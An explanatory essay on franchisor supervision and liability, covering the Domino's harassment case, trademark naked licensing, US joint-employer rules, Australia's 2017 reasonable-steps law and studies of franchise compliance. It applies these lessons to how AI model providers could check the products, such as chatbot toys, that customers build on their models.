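In a franchise, an independent business (the franchisee) pays a company (the franchisor) to use its name and method. The franchisee pays for the shop, hires the staff and keeps the profit after paying the franchisor a share of its sales. In American fast food that share is typically about 6% (Ji and Weil, 2009, *Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior?*). Diners see one brand and usually can't tell which outlets the franchisor runs itself. Franchisors have long had to judge things that don't show up in the accounts, such as whether a kitchen is clean or the staff are polite.

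### Manuals, inspections and mystery callers

The Supreme Court of California's 2014 decision in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* describes how Domino's supervised a franchised store in Southern California that Daniel Poff bought in 2008. Domino's had about 9,000 stores and ran only 500 of them itself.

Domino's mostly chose franchisees who had managed one of its stores for at least a year. Poff, one of these franchisees, also had to complete the company's training. His ten-year contract required him to follow a manual on ingredients, food handling, deliveries, uniforms, signs and much else. He had to buy the company's computer system, which let Domino's track some of his sales. Franchisors also commonly require approved products or suppliers, to stop franchisees from saving money by using cheaper ingredients.

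Claudia Lee, a Domino's "area leader", monitored 101 franchises. She testified that she visited Poff's store every two weeks and placed phone orders to check the food and service. Other inspectors came four times in a year, and Poff remembered two mystery callers. Domino's later sent him letters about unapproved products, deliveries outside his area, missing financial records and unpaid fees. It ended his contract in July 2009, and he apparently then filed for bankruptcy.

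### Why trademark law requires some control

A franchisor that doesn't supervise its franchisees can lose its trademark. US law protects trademarks partly because buyers rely on them as a sign of consistent quality. If the owner lets others use the mark without controlling what they sell, a practice lawyers call naked licensing, a court can rule that the owner has abandoned the mark.

A company called Barcamerica lost its rights in the name "Da Vinci" for wine after licensing it to a Californian winery under a contract with no quality controls. Barcamerica's owner said he had occasionally tasted the wine and had relied on the reputation of the winery's famous winemaker, who had since died. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that this wasn't enough to keep the rights, regardless of whether the wine was good.

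Trademark law penalises an owner for failing to monitor its licensees, even if nobody has been harmed. Model providers mostly avoid this penalty because the businesses that build on their models sell under their own names. The rule would apply if a provider licensed toymakers to print its badge on their packaging.

### Harassment at a Domino's franchise

Supervising a franchisee too closely carries a different legal risk. In November 2008 Poff hired Taylor Patterson to serve customers. She alleged that an assistant manager, Renee Miranda, made lewd comments and groped her whenever they shared a shift. Patterson told Poff, and her father contacted the police and Domino's. Poff suspended Miranda and investigated without reaching a conclusion, and Miranda stopped coming to work. Patterson soon resigned, believing that Poff had cut her hours because she complained. She sued Miranda, Poff's company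 and Domino's.

The court ruled for Domino's without a trial, by four votes to three. It held that a franchisor is responsible for how one of a franchisee's workers treats another only if the franchisor has kept or assumed a general right to control matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and dismissal. Detailed rules about pizza and uniforms aren't enough, because all franchises of this kind depend on them. Poff had hired Patterson himself, written his own harassment policy and decided how to respond to her complaint.

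Justice Kathryn Werdegar, dissenting, mostly accepted the test but thought a jury should apply it. Lee had told Poff to "get rid of this guy", meaning Miranda. She had also warned him that another employee was hurting his franchise, and he fired that man a few weeks later. Poff testified that franchisees who ignored Lee were "out of business very quickly". Werdegar argued that if Domino's could force Poff to fire people, it was their employer too, whatever the contract said. The dissent seems stronger here, since the court only had to decide whether there was enough evidence to hold a trial.

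The majority also noted that Domino's had no procedure for harassment complaints from franchisees' staff. Patterson's father had used a phone line meant for customer complaints about food or service. The court added that a franchisor with general control can't escape liability merely by having no policy. But a franchisor without that control now has a reason to stay out of harassment complaints, because a hotline that might help franchisees' workers might also help a later claimant argue that the franchisor was in charge.

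Two older Californian cases that the court discussed show the same problem. In 1967 a court held the dance-school company Arthur Murray liable for lessons that a customer had paid for and never received, because it controlled almost everything its franchisee did. In 1992 another court considered the death of a teenager, allegedly from smoking clove cigarettes that a franchised 7-Eleven store had sold. It cleared the company behind 7-Eleven because the franchisees alone had decided to stock the cigarettes and the company had no power to stop them.

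Courts in several other states ask whether the franchisor controlled the particular part of the business that caused the injury. This test would be less favorable to a model provider. It would protect the provider if a child choked on a loose eye from a toy bear built on its model, but much less if the bear gave dangerous advice, because the provider controls the model more than any other part of the toy.

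### US joint-employer rules in late 2026

A franchisor can also be liable as a "joint employer". *Franchisor Power as Employment Control* explains that under this doctrine, a lead company that influences working conditions at a smaller company is responsible for breaches of employment law there. American regulators have repeatedly changed how much influence makes a company liable.

The National Labor Relations Board, which deals with union rights, adopted a broad test in 2023 that counted indirect control and control a company had never used. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2024, which left in place a narrower test from 2020 that requires substantial direct and immediate control.

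The Labor Department has a separate joint-employer rule for wages and proposed a new version in 2026. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger labour protections, estimated that the proposal would cost workers at least $3.7 billion a year (Gruenberg, *New Trump rule to cost workers $3.7 billion yearly*, June 2026). The department has since issued a final rule on who counts as an employee at all, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), but the joint-employer proposal still seems to be unfinished. According to the International Franchise Association (2026), several states have exempted franchisors or limited their liability, while others have widened it.

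This uncertainty makes it risky for a franchisor to help its franchisees manage their staff. A training course on overtime pay might be harmless under one administration's rule but count as evidence of control under the next.

### Australia's reasonable-steps law

An official inquiry in Australia found that some 7-Eleven franchisees had systematically underpaid migrant workers. The Parliament of Australia's *Coffee franchisor in a froth* explains that a 2017 law then made franchisors responsible for underpayments by franchisees if they knew or reasonably should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. The law covers only franchisors with significant influence or control over the franchisee's affairs.

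To decide whether the franchisor took reasonable steps, a court can look at the franchisor's size and resources, whether it taught franchisees the law, how it checked their compliance and how it handled complaints. If the franchisor has to compensate workers, it can try to recover the money from the franchisee.

The Australian law concerns pay and similar entitlements rather than harassment, so the two countries' rules don't cover the same ground. But they give a franchisor very different reasons to act:

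| What the franchisor does | Likely effect under the Californian test | Likely effect under the Australian law |
|---|---|---|
| Sets standards for food and uniforms | Not enough for liability | May help to show that the law covers it |
| Takes complaints from franchisees' workers | May count as evidence of control | Counts as a step towards a defence |
| Checks how franchisees treat their staff | May count as evidence of control | Counts as a step towards a defence |
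| Never checks | Usually safe if it has no general control | Liable if it should have known |

The regulator took more than five years to bring its first case. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *85 Degrees franchisor faces Court* (2023) announced proceedings against the Australian arm of a Taiwanese café chain. Eight of its franchised outlets in Sydney had underpaid nine workers a total of A$32,321 in 2019. The franchisees later repaid the money, according to the law firm Sprintlaw. The franchisor admitted that it could reasonably have been expected to know about the breaches, and that from April 2019 it knew similar breaches were likely, because the ombudsman had written to it.

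In June 2024 the court penalised the franchisor 85 Degrees A$1.44 million, about 45 times the underpayment. The penalties were the third highest the Fair Work Ombudsman had ever obtained, according to its *85 Degrees franchisor penalised $1.44 million* (2024). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the company has since left Australia.

A penalty that large should get other franchisors' attention. But the Federal Court of Australia's *Fair Work Ombudsman v 85 Degrees Coffee Australia Pty Ltd* (2024) records that 85 Degrees admitted the breaches, so the case offers little guidance on how much checking would have been enough. One case also can't show whether the law has reduced underpayment.

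### Do franchised outlets behave worse?

A franchisee keeps all the savings from cutting corners but bears only part of the damage to the brand. Suppose an outlet saves $10,000 a year by cleaning less often, and the resulting bad reputation costs the chain $50,000 in profit. If the outlet bears only $2,000 of that loss, its owner still comes out $8,000 ahead. A franchisor that cut the same corners in its own shops would bear far more of the loss.

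Ji and Weil tested this idea on wages, using 1,768 government investigations of outlets of the 20 largest American fast-food brands between 2001 and 2005. Franchised outlets owed workers about $1,022 more per investigation in unpaid minimum wages and overtime than brand-owned outlets did. After adjusting for brand, area, staff numbers and other factors, the researchers estimated the difference at $4,265.

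The $4,265 figure can't be the average gap in money actually owed, because the average debt across all outlets was only $1,350 and about 60% of investigations found no violation. It comes from a statistical model designed for data with many zeros. The investigators also didn't choose outlets at random, and about 95% of those in the sample were franchised. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The published version, Ji and Weil's *The Impact of Franchising on Labor Standards Compliance* (2015), also found far more violations at franchised outlets.

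*Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, by Jin and Leslie, uses a better natural experiment. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors already scored each restaurant's hygiene out of 100, but diners had rarely seen the results. The paper covers 127,111 hygiene inspections of 24,304 restaurants in the county between July 1995 and December 1998.

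| | Before grade cards | After grade cards |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all restaurants | 76.8 | 89.6 |
| Company-owned outlets' lead over franchised ones, all chains | About 1 point | Negligible |
| The same lead at Burger King | 4.9 points | 0.1 points |

The gap closed once diners could see how clean each outlet was, because a dirty outlet could no longer rely on the chain's good name to attract them. This supports the explanation that franchisees had been relying on a reputation they did too little to maintain. However, 20 outlets changed from company ownership to franchising before the cards were introduced, and their average score rose from 78.9 to 83.2, which is evidence against this explanation. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of any kind may make improvements when they take over.

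The gap was also small for most chains, and chain restaurants were cleaner overall than comparable independents. A franchise may therefore be worse than the franchisor's own shop but still better than a business with no brand to protect. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Labor Standards Compliance in Low-Wage Industries* describes a similar pattern in Weil's research on employment law, where branded businesses tended to comply better than unbranded ones.

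Later studies mostly agree that franchising carries some extra risk, though their comparisons differ:

- **Ontario.** Easton, Noack and Vosko (2020), in *Are franchisees more prone to employment standards violations than other businesses?*, found that franchisees were more likely than other businesses to break employment rules and less likely to repay what they owed. The results varied a lot by industry.
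- **Alcohol sales.** Utgård, Nygaard and Dahlstrom (2015), in *Franchising, local market characteristics and alcohol sales to minors*, sent minors to try to buy alcohol. They found only partial support for their prediction that franchised stores would sell it more often than a chain's own stores.
- **Sick leave.** Costa, Schneider and Weil (2025), in *Franchising Job Quality Gap and the Effects of New Labor Standards*, found that workers at heavily franchised fast-food brands were much less likely to have paid sick leave. When states required it, the share of workers without it fell by about 26 percentage points more at those brands than at the others. A few large chains dominate the data, so some of the study's other results are very uncertain.

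A critic writing for the Cato Institute disputes that franchisees cut corners on pay, citing a survey that the International Franchise Association commissioned. The critic consults for the association. The survey compares franchises with independent businesses, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether franchises pay worse than outlets the brand owns.

A model provider's customers may be even more tempted than franchisees to cut corners. If a toymaker skips safety testing, some of the bad publicity falls on the provider and on careful toymakers that use the same model. Providers and franchisors, like principals in finance, may also hesitate to act against a business that earns them a lot of money.

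### Laws against sudden termination

A franchisor's strongest threat is to end the contract, but some US states restrict when and how it can do so. California requires good cause, which generally means the franchisee has substantially failed to comply with the contract and hasn't fixed the problem after at least 60 days' notice. The franchisor can terminate immediately in some cases, such as when keeping the outlet open would endanger public health or safety. Wisconsin generally requires 90 days' notice and gives the franchisee 60 days to correct the fault.

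Supporters of these laws point out that a franchisee may have put its savings into a shop that is worth little without the franchisor's brand. A franchisor could end the contract over a trivial breach and take over a profitable site. Poff's testimony also shows how the threat of termination can make a franchisee treat an area leader's advice as an order.

Franchisors reply that the laws protect bad operators and hurt good ones, because customers who have a poor meal at one shop avoid others in the chain. If removing a franchisee becomes slow and expensive, a franchisor may open more of its own shops or accept only wealthy applicants. Both sides have a point, and California's exception for public danger covers the cases where delay would do the most harm.

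Most businesses that build on AI models have a weaker case for similar protection, because they can usually change supplier without losing their premises or name. A clinic that has spent months testing one model has a stronger case. For customers like this, a law could require the provider to have good cause and allow 60 days to fix a fault before ending the contract, while letting it suspend a dangerous feature at once. The law would also have to limit long suspensions, or a provider could avoid these requirements by suspending a customer indefinitely.

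### What model providers could copy

Lee could judge Poff's pizza without listening to diners' conversations. Similarly, a provider can inspect a customer's product, or buy and try it, without reading what end users write. PIRG's sign-up test showed that outsiders can check a provider in much the same way.

Test purchases can change behaviour as well as reveal it. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* reports on a local authority that gave shops information, sent in young-looking buyers and told the shops how they had done. Refusals to sell rose from 70.4% to 95.8% in these shops and from 80.0% to 85.2% in a comparison group. The comparison group had less room to improve, which may account for part of the difference. But CrimeSolutions, a US government site that reviews research, describes a trial in 24 communities in Oregon and Texas in which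 similar visits led alcohol sellers to check ID more often.

Written promises alone seem to achieve less. The Center for Alcohol Policy's *Responsible Retailing Forum Releases Second Research Brief in Series on Underage Sales* describes agreements in which retail chains promised state attorneys general better training and supervision. At ExxonMobil, the chain the researchers studied closely, ID checks didn't improve. The researchers then had their test buyers give the clerk and manager immediate feedback.

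A provider could do the same with a chatbot toy by sending the maker a transcript of any bad conversation on the day of the test, with a date for a retest. It should buy the toy from an ordinary shop, because a dishonest maker might send the provider a safer version. Testing 500 sensitive products for two hours, four times a year, would take 4,000 hours, or the work of two or three people. Regular contact would take more staff. At Lee's workload of 101 businesses, a provider would need about 1,000 people to cover 100,000 customers, but only five for the riskiest 500.

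The Australian law could also be a model for AI. Under a similar law, a provider with enough control over a product would be liable for harm it knew or should have known about, unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A provider that asked about the AI teddy bear, tested it and made the toymaker fix the faults would have a good defence, even if the bear later failed in some new way. A provider that never asked what its customer was selling would have a weak defence. Unlike the Californian test, which can reward a company for staying uninvolved, such a law would reward a provider for checking its customers' products.

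The defence has some drawbacks. Providers might do whatever produces the best paperwork, as some British financial firms did with their annual reviews. They might also store more private conversations to prove they were supervising, so the law should state that product tests and complaint lines can be enough for ordinary products. And a child who has been hurt still needs compensation, even if the provider was careful. Lawmakers could therefore allow the defence against fines and leave compensation to product liability law, which already lets some injured people claim from an AI supplier.

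### Where franchising is a poor guide

Diners who find a dirty Burger King blame the brand, but parents whose child hears something obscene from an AI toy will probably blame the toymaker, because they often don't know which company's model the toy uses. The model provider may escape bad publicity unless a journalist or consumer group names it, so it has less reason than a franchisor to supervise for the sake of its reputation.

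This also makes it harder to copy the Los Angeles grade cards. A shop could display a safety grade for each toy, and parents could use it without knowing anything about the model. But they couldn't tell which provider's toymakers kept getting bad grades unless the label also named the model. Grades would also need updating whenever a toymaker changed the model or its instructions, which can happen overnight without visibly changing the toy.

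The threat of termination is also weaker, since most customers can switch models far faster than Poff could have turned his shop into another chain's restaurant. A provider has more power over a customer that needs an ability no other model offers, or that has built its product around a fine-tuned model it can't take elsewhere. It has to assume that any other customer may switch providers to avoid an expensive safety fix.
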